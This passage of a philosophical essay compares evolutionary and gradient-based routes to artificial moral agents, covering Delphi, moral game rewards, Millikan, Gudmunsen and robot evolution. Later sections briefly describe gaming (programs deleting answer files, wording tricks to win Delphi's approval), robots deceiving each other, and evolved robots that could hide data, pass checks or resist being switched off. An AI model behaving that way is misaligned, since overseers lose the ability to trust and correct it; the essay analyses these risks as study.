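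In 2024, Tennant and colleagues used gradients and a reward based on consequences to train language models to play games like the prisoner's dilemma. The rewards came from moral theories. Suppose again that an agent can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3. If the reward is the agent's own payoff, helping earns −1. A utilitarian reward adds up both players' payoffs, so helping earns +2. A deontological reward, based on duties, might deduct points whenever the agent refuses to help someone who has just helped it.

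In this set-up, a formula calculates the reward from what happened in the game, so nobody has to judge each move. But people chose the formula, so human morality still enters the training, through one general rule instead of many opinions. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that the trained models also followed their moral rule in similar games. It gives two reasons to doubt that this proves they had learned something general. The new games were very similar to the training games, and the training was very long.

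*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used formulas from economics to calculate the best move for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those moves by supervised learning. Like Delphi's examples, these gave a right answer for each situation, but the answers came from payoffs and a theory of preferences rather than from a survey of opinion.

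Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, propose combining the two approaches by evolving neural networks on human judgements. Their agent would learn from data about how people behave instead of following explicit moral rules. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, also by Howard and Muntean, defines the agent's task as sorting actions into morally right, wrong or neutral. Evolution would alter the networks' weights, structure and learning rules, and keep the networks that solved moral problems best. Howard and Muntean regard the resulting habits of judgement as artificial virtues.

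Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, objects that morally excellent agents might never appear, even with unlimited computing power, because the search space is enormous, mutation is random, and Howard and Muntean never define fitness clearly. Their only results are fragmentary and come from an experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data.

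Training by gradients doesn't guarantee good agents either, so the lack of a guarantee isn't a strong objection on its own. The unclear fitness measure is a more serious problem, because selection can't favour better moral judgement until somebody specifies how to score it. The size of the search matters less than it seemed to in 2022, because evolution strategies now work on large language models and methods such as ESSA shrink the search. A researcher could evolve a language model to match the judgements in the Norm Bank.

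It's less clear why anyone would want to evolve a model like Delphi. Every situation in the Norm Bank comes with a right answer, and backpropagation uses that information much more efficiently than evolution does, as it did in the earlier comparison on images of digits. Evolution would make more sense if the score had no useful derivative, for example if it measured whether a model's judgements were consistent across many rewordings. Evolved models are known to be robust to changes in their weights, but that is no particular reason to expect an evolved Delphi to give the same judgement whether the drums start at 12:15 or 12:30.

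The table summarises the four combinations:

| | Scored on human judgements | Scored on consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based training | Delphi | Language models with moral rewards in games |
| Evolutionary search | The networks proposed by Howard and Muntean | The robots that evolved to share food or mislead each other |

### Sharing a fishing ground

Much depends on the target. Suppose several agents share a fishing ground. An agent that limits its catch loses 3 points' worth of fish but leaves the others 4 points more in total, so the group gains 1 point.

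A model trained on human judgements can classify overfishing as wrong in every setting, whether the agent shares the water with relatives or strangers, without having to give up any fish itself. If the data and the model are good enough, this is true for both evolutionary search and gradient-based training, because both are used to match the same judgements.

When agents are selected for the consequences of their actions, the result depends on whose catch is counted. If selection is based on each agent's own catch, it favours restraint only when relatedness exceeds 0.75, because Hamilton's rule requires relatedness times 4 to be more than 3.

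| Search method | What the score counts | Effect of restraint on the score | What the agents learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, relatedness 0.5 | Own catch | 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 | Overfishing |
| Evolution, relatedness 0.8 | Own catch | 0.8 × 4 − 3 = +0.2 | Restraint |
| Evolution between groups | The group's catch | 4 − 3 = +1 | Restraint |
| Gradients | Own catch | −3 | Overfishing |
| Gradients | The group's catch | 4 − 3 = +1 | Restraint |

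Gradient-based training and evolutionary search both produce restraint when the score counts the whole group's catch, as long as the evolving groups differ in how much their members hold back. Both can also produce overfishing when the score counts only an agent's own catch. A researcher who compared a gradient-trained agent scored on the group's catch with an evolved agent scored on its own might wrongly conclude that the training method, rather than the score, made the first agent more moral.

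The search method matters when all the agents in a group are copies of one network and the score counts each agent's own catch. In evolution, a mutation that favours restraint affects every copy. Each copy loses 3 points by holding back but gains 4 because the others hold back too, so the mutation spreads. A standard policy gradient method samples each copy's action separately and scores it by that copy's own catch. If one copy happens to hold back, the others are no more likely to do so. That copy loses 3 points, and training makes restraint less likely for all of them.

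Identical agents fishing the same water can learn opposite behaviour because evolutionary search and gradient-based training add randomness in different places. A designer can remove the difference by judging each action by the group's catch, which lets gradient-based training reinforce restraint.

### New situations and inherited bias

Delphi accepts any situation described in English, including many that its crowdworkers never considered. This is a big advantage over the evolved robots, whose networks accept only their own sensor readings. A robot that evolved to share food cannot respond to a question about lying. But accepting a description doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, as the example of genocide and jobs shows. Language models trained with moral rewards fall somewhere in between, because they accept any description but their moral training covers only a few games.

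Evolved agents and models trained on human judgements also respond differently when the environment changes. If the fish multiplied so quickly that heavy fishing harmed nobody, selection would soon favour agents that caught more. A model trained on old judgements might keep labelling heavy fishing as wrong until someone collected new ones. Evolved agents have this advantage only while selection continues. In the public goods experiment described earlier, agents kept following their evolved rule to contribute everything even after contributions became harmful.

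Human prejudices come from human data, whatever the search method. An evolved network trained on the Norm Bank would learn from the same skewed opinions about poor people as Delphi. Robots with random starting weights have no such opinions, but selection can make them favour others who share their traits. In the fishing example, agents with a relatedness of 0.8 hold back for each other, while the same selection among strangers produces agents that take everything. Most people would call it unfair to respect only those who share your traits. Language models trained on consequences may have both problems, since they start with the biases of their original training text.

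### Exploiting the gaps and correcting the mistakes

Each target has gaps that a search can exploit. A language model trained to get high scores from Delphi could learn to mention new jobs when describing harmful plans. Evolution and gradients could both find this trick, because it requires only a slight change in wording. When consequences are the target, the gaps are in the environment or the formula, as with the evolved programs that deleted the files containing the correct answers.

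Moral rewards can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose the utilitarian agent from the game above meets a partner that never helps. Over ten meetings, the agent gives up 10 points and its partner gains 30. The agent's reward is +20, so training doesn't discourage it from being exploited. Selection on individual payoffs would remove such an agent from a mixed population, but it would also remove much of the kindness that made exploitation possible. Conditional helpers can stay kind without being so easily exploited if they meet the same partners again or know their reputations.

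Mistakes are easiest to correct when people can point to a wrong verdict and supply a better one. Jiang and colleagues selected about 78,000 questions that visitors had asked Delphi, many about race, gender and other identities, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. Delphi+, a new version trained on these corrections, gave answers that contradicted 0.7% of the statements about human rights, compared with 1.3% for the original Delphi, and was just as accurate on the Norm Bank.

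Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. It breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's judgement of each part and the results of rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that best fits them. For "mass genocide for greater good", the rule against killing and the judgement of genocide outweigh the approval of a greater good. This version was 3.7% more accurate on deliberately difficult situations and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. People can also see which judgements led to the verdict and change a faulty rule.

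An agent evolved on the consequences of its actions has no set of human moral judgements for researchers to correct. If robots mislead each other about food, researchers can't tell them that this is wrong. They can change the score or the mix of robots in each colony, but then they have to run selection again and check what evolves. A language model trained with moral rewards is easier to correct, because someone can rewrite the reward formula or give the model new instructions, but they can only find out whether the correction worked by watching what the model does in new situations.

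## Could an evolved agent follow moral norms rather than merely match them?

An evolved agent could probably follow moral norms in principle, but the simple agents that researchers have evolved from scratch don't. Language models can recognise and correct breaches of a norm, though they learned this from human text rather than through selection. The simple agents' helpful behaviour exists only because it worked for their ancestors, so it isn't a coincidence. Philosophers who study rules have described this middle ground between following a norm and matching it by coincidence, and their work helps to identify what these agents lack.

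### Matching a norm and following it

Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* borrows an example from the philosopher James Moor. A cash machine pays out the right amount, as an honest bank clerk would, but honesty plays no part in how it works. Its behaviour is norm-conforming, meaning that it matches a norm, whatever the cause. The clerk's behaviour is norm-governed, meaning that the clerk pays the right amount because the customer is owed it, and treats a miscount as an error to correct.

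Behaviour is therefore norm-governed only if it occurs because of the norm and the agent can treat departures from the norm as errors. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second.

Wilfrid Sellars described such a case in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), where he tried to explain how anyone learns the rules of a language. If following a rule always means understanding it and deciding to obey, a child would need to understand the rules of English before learning English. That would require another language with its own rules, and so on without end. Sellars concluded that some behaviour, which he called pattern-governed, must occur because of a system of rules even though the agent doesn't have the rules in mind.

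His example was the honeybee's dance. A bee that returns from a clover field makes a series of turns and wiggles that guide other bees to the flowers. Bees that moved in this way helped their colonies find food and survive, so bees today inherit the movements. Each wiggle therefore occurs because it belongs to a pattern that worked, even though no bee plans the dance.

Sellars thought that children begin to speak in a similar way, but through training by adults rather than natural selection. Unlike the bees, children have teachers who already follow the rules and correct them, and they eventually learn to do the same. In later work, Sellars distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but any duty falls on the people who maintain it. If robots ought to share their food, the duty may likewise fall on their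 designer.

### How a history of selection can define an error

Any record of behaviour fits many different rules. The philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined someone who had only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit ordinary addition, but also a strange rule that gives the same results for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 for everything else. Asking what the person would do with larger numbers doesn't settle which rule they were following, because people also tend to make mistakes.

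Ruth Millikan answered this puzzle in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990). A male hoverfly hovers until a female passes, then darts after her. A formula gives the angle he must turn to intercept her, based on how her image moves across his eye. He has inherited a mechanism that made his ancestors' turns fit this formula often enough for them to catch mates, though he doesn't know the formula.

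A second formula could agree with the first on every past chase and differ only at some speed that no hoverfly has met, but the extra exception wouldn't help explain why the ancestors succeeded. Millikan argues that the mechanism's purpose is to follow the rule that does explain their success. A fly that turns the wrong way has therefore made an error, even if most flies would do the same. A fly that makes the right turn but catches a pebble has followed the turning rule and failed in its further purpose of reaching a mate.

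One drawback of this view is that two identical agents can differ in whether they make errors. If lightning assembled a perfect copy of a hoverfly, the copy would have no ancestors, so none of its turns would be right or wrong. Millikan accepts this kind of result, while critics take it as a reason to look for norms in how an agent works now.

### Testing an evolved cooperator

The robots that evolved to share food, described earlier, pass Sellars's test. Their small networks contain no explicit rule about sharing, but they share because sharing spread among their ancestors. On Millikan's account, they can also fail. A robot that keeps every item because of a fault is no longer doing what made its ancestors' weights spread.

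However, the robot can't treat this as an error, because nothing in it registers the failure or leads it to make up for the food it kept. It therefore has only the first part of norm-governed behaviour.

The standard that selection sets may not be moral, either. Some of the signalling robots evolved to mislead their competitors about food. By Millikan's standard, a misleading light is working properly, and a robot that reveals the food has malfunctioned. So selection can explain how an agent can make errors at all, but the behaviour that counts as an error may be morally right.

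Axelrod's agents come closer in one respect, because they punish others for defecting. But they still defect when they are unlikely to be seen, and they have no equivalent of guilt about it. An agent that followed the norm would apply it to its own behaviour even when nobody was watching.

A researcher could test whether a more capable agent follows a norm by interfering with its actions, for example by making it take food it was about to leave for another agent. An agent that follows a norm of fair shares should give the food back, or at least take less next time, even if there is no penalty for keeping it. It should also do this in situations unlike those in which it evolved, since selection could produce a fixed habit of returning food.

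A second test is whether the agent can distinguish moral norms from conventional ones. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that having moral concepts requires at least this ability. Children usually say that hitting someone would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that a teacher can change the rule about talking in class. If an agent stopped treating theft as wrong once someone cancelled the rule against it, it would have learned only a convention.

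### Gudmunsen's argument for evolution

In his University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that evolution is the most promising way to create artificial moral agents. He wants them mainly as a check on human thinking. People can correct one another's individual biases, but they can't easily detect biases that all humans share, and he thinks asking more people would do little to help.

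He sets two conditions for moral agency. The agent must respond to moral reasons about as well as an average human, across a similar range of situations and with similar precision. It must also be responsible for its actions in general, which requires autonomy, so its actions have to be its own. He believes machines can meet the first condition, but usually in a way that rules out the second.

Gudmunsen's example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine. Its designers build a huge database of human moral decisions, each with a detailed record of the circumstances. When the machine faces a hostage crisis, it finds a past crisis that matches in every relevant way and does what the human negotiator did. If the situation changes, it searches again and might switch from a cautious negotiator's tactics to an aggressive one's. Even so, Gudmunsen argues that it would respond to moral reasons about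 as competently as people do.

The trouble is that the machine always defers to someone else. Gudmunsen uses a case from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that eating it is wrong. She accepts this without thinking about it further. Many philosophers believe that something has gone wrong here, although relying on a friend for a train time would be fine. They offer several explanations:

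- Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she may not realise that the same reasons apply to chicken.
- Her new belief doesn't express her own character and values.
- It's very hard to know whose moral judgement deserves this much trust.

Gudmunsen relies on the second explanation. The machine copies other people's judgements in everything it does, so its moral conduct isn't its own. He extends the argument to systems that learn from human feedback and, less confidently, to large language models. The argument would clearly apply to Delphi, which learned its verdicts from crowdworkers.

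He thinks the first explanation doesn't count against the machine, because anything that responds adequately to moral reasons must understand them. This is hard to accept because he also concedes that the machine may be unable to identify or understand the reasons behind its actions, and Hills takes moral understanding to be a grasp of how reasons support a conclusion. A machine that looks up answers seems to lack understanding and autonomy. People who rely on its verdicts would be worse off than Eleanor, who could at least ask her friend to explain.

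### Why being designed might matter

A designer could avoid deference by giving a machine general moral abilities instead of a list of verdicts. But Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even this machine couldn't be responsible, because programming an agent's character is too much like manipulating it. Gudmunsen develops their argument using a story by Alfred Mele. Diana assembles a human zygote atom by atom, knowing it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will do exactly what she wants. Ernie reasons well and acts on his own values, but many people feel he isn't responsible for what he does.

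The standard reply is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, so if Ernie isn't responsible, nobody is. Gudmunsen answers that Ernie is different because another agent, Diana, is the "causal source" of his actions, meaning the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to them. Parents aren't usually the causal source of their child's actions, because they decide to have a child without controlling which genes it gets.

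On this view, a designed agent can be autonomous only if its actions come mainly from something other than another agent. Either pure chance or evolution would qualify. Gudmunsen doubts that chance could produce a coherent agent, but evolution has produced moral agents once before.

He describes their history in three stages. Bees help their colony through fixed biological impulses. Chimpanzees also have emotions, some grasp of what others want, and conflicts between selfish and helpful desires, so they can respond to a wider range of reasons. Humans also have language and concepts. If someone believes that well-being matters and learns that an unfamiliar animal can suffer, they can infer a duty towards it without having evolved to care about it.

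Gudmunsen thinks existing evolutionary methods fail his test because designers still determine too much. He makes this objection to machine learning, even when it is nominally evolutionary, and to Avida, a program for evolving digital organisms. In one Avida experiment, organisms evolved to help genetically similar organisms, but only after Jeff Clune and colleagues had added that ability to the list of possible mutations.

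Gudmunsen therefore proposes a much richer simulation, with changing climates, many ways to survive, and physical laws detailed enough for new kinds of body and brain to evolve from something like cells. He thinks it would have a high chance of producing moral abilities like those of chimpanzees, and a lower but still significant chance of producing human-like ones. That seems optimistic because, as he points out, conceptual language has evolved only once on Earth, and nobody knows exactly why.

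### Is choosing the environment still design?

Somebody still has to build the simulated world. In the food-sharing experiment, the researchers chose how closely related the robots were, how much a robot lost by sharing and how much others gained, and these choices determined whether the robots became generous. By Gudmunsen's own test, the researchers look like the source of the generosity.

He replies that in a sufficiently complex world, an organism's evolutionary history would have a stronger connection to its actions than the designer's initial choices would. This reply may work if the designer starts the simulation and accepts whatever evolves. But someone who wants moral agents will probably stop a run that produces agents that cheat, change the settings and try again. The surviving agents then depend on the designer's wishes much as Ernie depends on Diana's. Choosing the settings at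 random wouldn't fully solve this. Gudmunsen himself argues that a designer still has too much influence when an agent's desires are picked at random from a list the designer wrote.

A more basic question is why it should matter whether someone's values came from an agent. Gudmunsen accepts that if a freak electrical storm rewrote someone's values, that person would remain autonomous, but not if somebody had arranged the storm. The victim has the same values and abilities in both cases and had no say in either. If it doesn't matter whether somebody arranged the storm, evolution loses its advantage over design, and an agent designed with the right abilities could be responsible too.

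Evolution might still have an advantage on Millikan's account. Gudmunsen says that if evolution determines what mental states are for, most AI systems probably don't have real beliefs or desires, because they have no evolutionary history. He adds that a history of design might serve instead. Gradient-based training could serve too, since it also preserves changes in a network because of what they achieved.

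### Morality as a constraint that pays

In "Artificial Morality" (1992), Peter Danielson wanted to show that moral behaviour could be rational, even for an agent that cares only about its own interests. He set aside the question of where such an agent came from. For Danielson, a moral agent limits its pursuit of its own interests in a way that benefits others, and a rational agent does well, judged by its own preferences. His agents were short computer programs that played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing a move, they could find out how a partner would respond, so an agent's moral character could affect how others treated it.

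Suppose again that an agent can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3, and that the two meet only once. A conditional cooperator helps any partner that will help it in return. A reciprocal cooperator helps such a partner only if the partner would refuse to help should the reciprocal cooperator refuse. The table shows what each agent scores with each type, including its own.

| Agent | Meets one that always helps | Meets one that never helps | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
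|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Never helps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Both kinds of cooperator do better than the agent that never helps, although they give up a point each time they help. Constraint benefits them because partners can see it and respond to it. Danielson's agents are also closer to following a rule than the robots, because their programs contain the condition for helping and apply it to each partner.

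But the reciprocal cooperator gets the highest total by taking 3 points from the agent that always helps and giving nothing back. Danielson accepted that rational morality could permit this, though most people would call it exploiting someone's kindness. The reciprocal cooperator's rule also gives it no reason to help partners who can't tell what it will do or are too weak to offer anything in return.

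Danielson and Gudmunsen therefore disagree about what a machine needs besides good behaviour. Danielson needs to show that the machine's constraint serves its interests, but a programmer can write that constraint by hand. Gudmunsen would deny that a hand-written program is a moral agent, because its rule comes from the programmer. Neither condition is enough by itself, because an agent could benefit from its rule, or have evolved without a designer, and still see nothing wrong with cheating someone who trusted it.

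### Fitness and moral truth

Even an agent that judged and corrected its own behaviour might have the wrong norms, because selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, whether or not it is right. Sharon Street argued in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) that humans already have this problem. She was arguing against moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone values.

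Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, including the welfare of their own children. Street asks moral realists how this influence relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, human values could be right only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist might reply that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. A simpler explanation is that parents who felt they should feed their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct.

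David Enoch later offered a realist answer. He suggests that survival, or something closely connected to it, is at least somewhat good. Selection leads creatures to value things that help them survive, so their values tend to be roughly right, and reasoning can improve them from there. Whether this argument applies to artificial agents depends on what their environment rewards. Nothing seems good about the points that robots earned by misleading others, so agents that came to value such points would start with poor values.

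Street's own answer is constructivist. She thinks what is valuable depends on the values people already hold and what follows from them. On this view, there is no independent truth for evolution to miss, although people can still be wrong about what their own values imply. But if an evolved agent's deepest values favoured deceiving strangers, and no amount of reflection on those values changed its mind, then from its own standpoint it should deceive strangers.

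Street's challenge also affects Gudmunsen's reason for wanting such agents. If they evolved to value reciprocity, their agreement with us might show only that reciprocity spreads in both their environment and ours. Disagreement would be more informative because it could reveal which human values depend on our species' particular history, but it still wouldn't show who was right.

### Norms that are too narrow or too strange

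Evolved norms could easily be parochial, as when agents show restraint only toward others that share their traits. But human morality probably began in a similar way, and people have extended it by arguing about whether distance, sex or species should make a difference. An evolved agent with concepts could extend its norms in the same way, whereas the norms of an agent with only fixed impulses would stay as narrow as the conditions that produced them.

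Evolved norms might also be so unfamiliar that humans couldn't accept them. Charles Darwin speculated that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Gudmunsen sees a non-human viewpoint as a benefit because it might challenge assumptions that humans never notice. This is a good reason to study such an agent's moral views, but not to let it act on them among people. We would also need to understand the agent well enough to tell an unfamiliar moral norm from something that isn't a moral norm.

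### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Many philosophers argue that an agent without conscious experience can't be moral. Carissa Véliz, for example, calls algorithms "moral zombies". She argues that because they feel nothing, they can't respond to moral reasons or be autonomous. If she is right, evolutionary search could produce a moral agent only if that agent were conscious.

Semler argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, the kind of consciousness involved when there is something it feels like to be in a state such as pain. In Semler's view, four abilities needed for moral agency can exist without it: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Intentional action, for instance, requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write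 on a whiteboard, without any particular feeling. The main theories of belief also define belief by representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles rather than by feelings.

These examples involve conscious people, even if a particular belief has no feeling attached to it. A critic could say that such beliefs count as beliefs only because they belong to a conscious mind. The theories of belief better support Semler's view, because a being that had never felt anything could still meet their conditions. But someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will reject those theories too.

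Gudmunsen reaches the same conclusion from how people recognise moral agents. We seem able to recognise them without first establishing whether they are conscious. An obvious objection is that we already know other humans are conscious, so he limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much less certain. This limit weakens the argument, since the clearest examples of moral agents are all human.

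Consciousness isn't enough for an agent to follow moral norms. Semler points out that toddlers can act but aren't moral agents, because they don't yet have moral concepts. Using a norm to correct one's own errors seems to depend on what a system can do, so there is no obvious reason it must involve feeling. It is harder to settle whether an agent that never felt guilt or sympathy could care about the norm.

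### Losing control of evolution

Gudmunsen thinks a designer should have as little influence as possible over what evolved agents do, which is a reason not to make them for anyone worried about safety. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, discuss physical robots that could reproduce using 3D printers and automated assembly. They call this second-order engineering because people would build a system that builds the robots. Evolution produces many failures and occasional large surprises, so the people in charge would have much less control over the result.

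Such robots could do serious harm without human-level intelligence. They might multiply until they used up local resources, like locusts. A robot selected for collecting material might also dismantle houses for the stone or cut up car tyres for the rubber, because damage doesn't affect selection unless the score counts it. Eiben and colleagues also worry that robots could evolve to manage human lives, as parents manage their children's, and that people could lose some of their autonomy even if the robots were kind.

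Their main safeguard is to allow reproduction only in a central facility, where people could limit the number of robots, test each new one and shut down the process if necessary. Designers could also try to give robots safe values, but values can mutate, so someone would have to check them in every new robot. The robots might also evolve to stop sharing data about themselves, or to have big eyes and appealing sounds that made people reluctant to switch them off. The checks would also favour robots that were good at passing them, as happened with Charles Ofria's digital organisms.

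These safeguards conflict with Gudmunsen's conditions. If people destroy every design that fails a safety test, their choices become a major cause of how the surviving robots behave. The more closely people supervise evolution, the less autonomous its products are in his sense. He concentrates on digital organisms, and keeping agents in a simulation reduces the danger, but the conflict would return if anyone wanted to use them outside the simulation.

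Responsibility is also a problem. Eiben and colleagues say it isn't clear how far designers are responsible for effects that appear several generations later. A genuine moral agent could answer for its own actions, but its many less capable ancestors couldn't answer for theirs. Keeping records of each robot's ancestry and inspecting designs before building them would help if someone understood the process well enough to act on what they found.

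### Harm to the agents that selection discards

Sealing a simulation doesn't protect the agents inside it, though it may protect people outside. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of what he calls mind crime. A powerful AI might simulate enormous numbers of conscious minds to learn about psychology, then delete them once they were no longer useful. He thinks mind crime would be especially hard to avoid if people tried to produce human-like intelligence by imitating biological evolution, which involved suffering on a vast scale.

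Existing experiments are very unlikely to raise this problem. One run of the food-sharing simulation included 800,000 robots, but each had only a tiny network. Gudmunsen's proposal is more worrying because he wants to evolve organisms with emotions, social bonds and conflicting desires, and they would be selected through competition and early death. The risk of harming them would grow as they became more like animals or people.

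Formosa and Ryan discuss a similar objection to creating conscious machines that people might enslave. They answer that this is a reason to treat such machines well, not a reason to avoid creating them, just as the wrongness of enslaving children isn't a reason not to have any. This answer doesn't transfer easily to evolution. People can have children without mistreating them, but selection works by letting some candidates leave fewer descendants than others, and it usually discards the less successful ones.

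A researcher could make the process gentler by letting unsuccessful agents live out their lives without reproducing, or by storing them instead of deleting them. Eiben and colleagues point out that if evolved robots deserve moral consideration, using the kill switch might be wrong, so concern for the agents could make them harder to control.

Whether such agents can be harmed may depend on whether they are conscious. If Semler is right, a moral agent could exist without feeling anything, and researchers might try to evolve one that couldn't suffer. But selection acts on behaviour, so it wouldn't reliably favour agents that felt nothing over agents that behaved identically but suffered. Researchers have no agreed test for telling the two apart.
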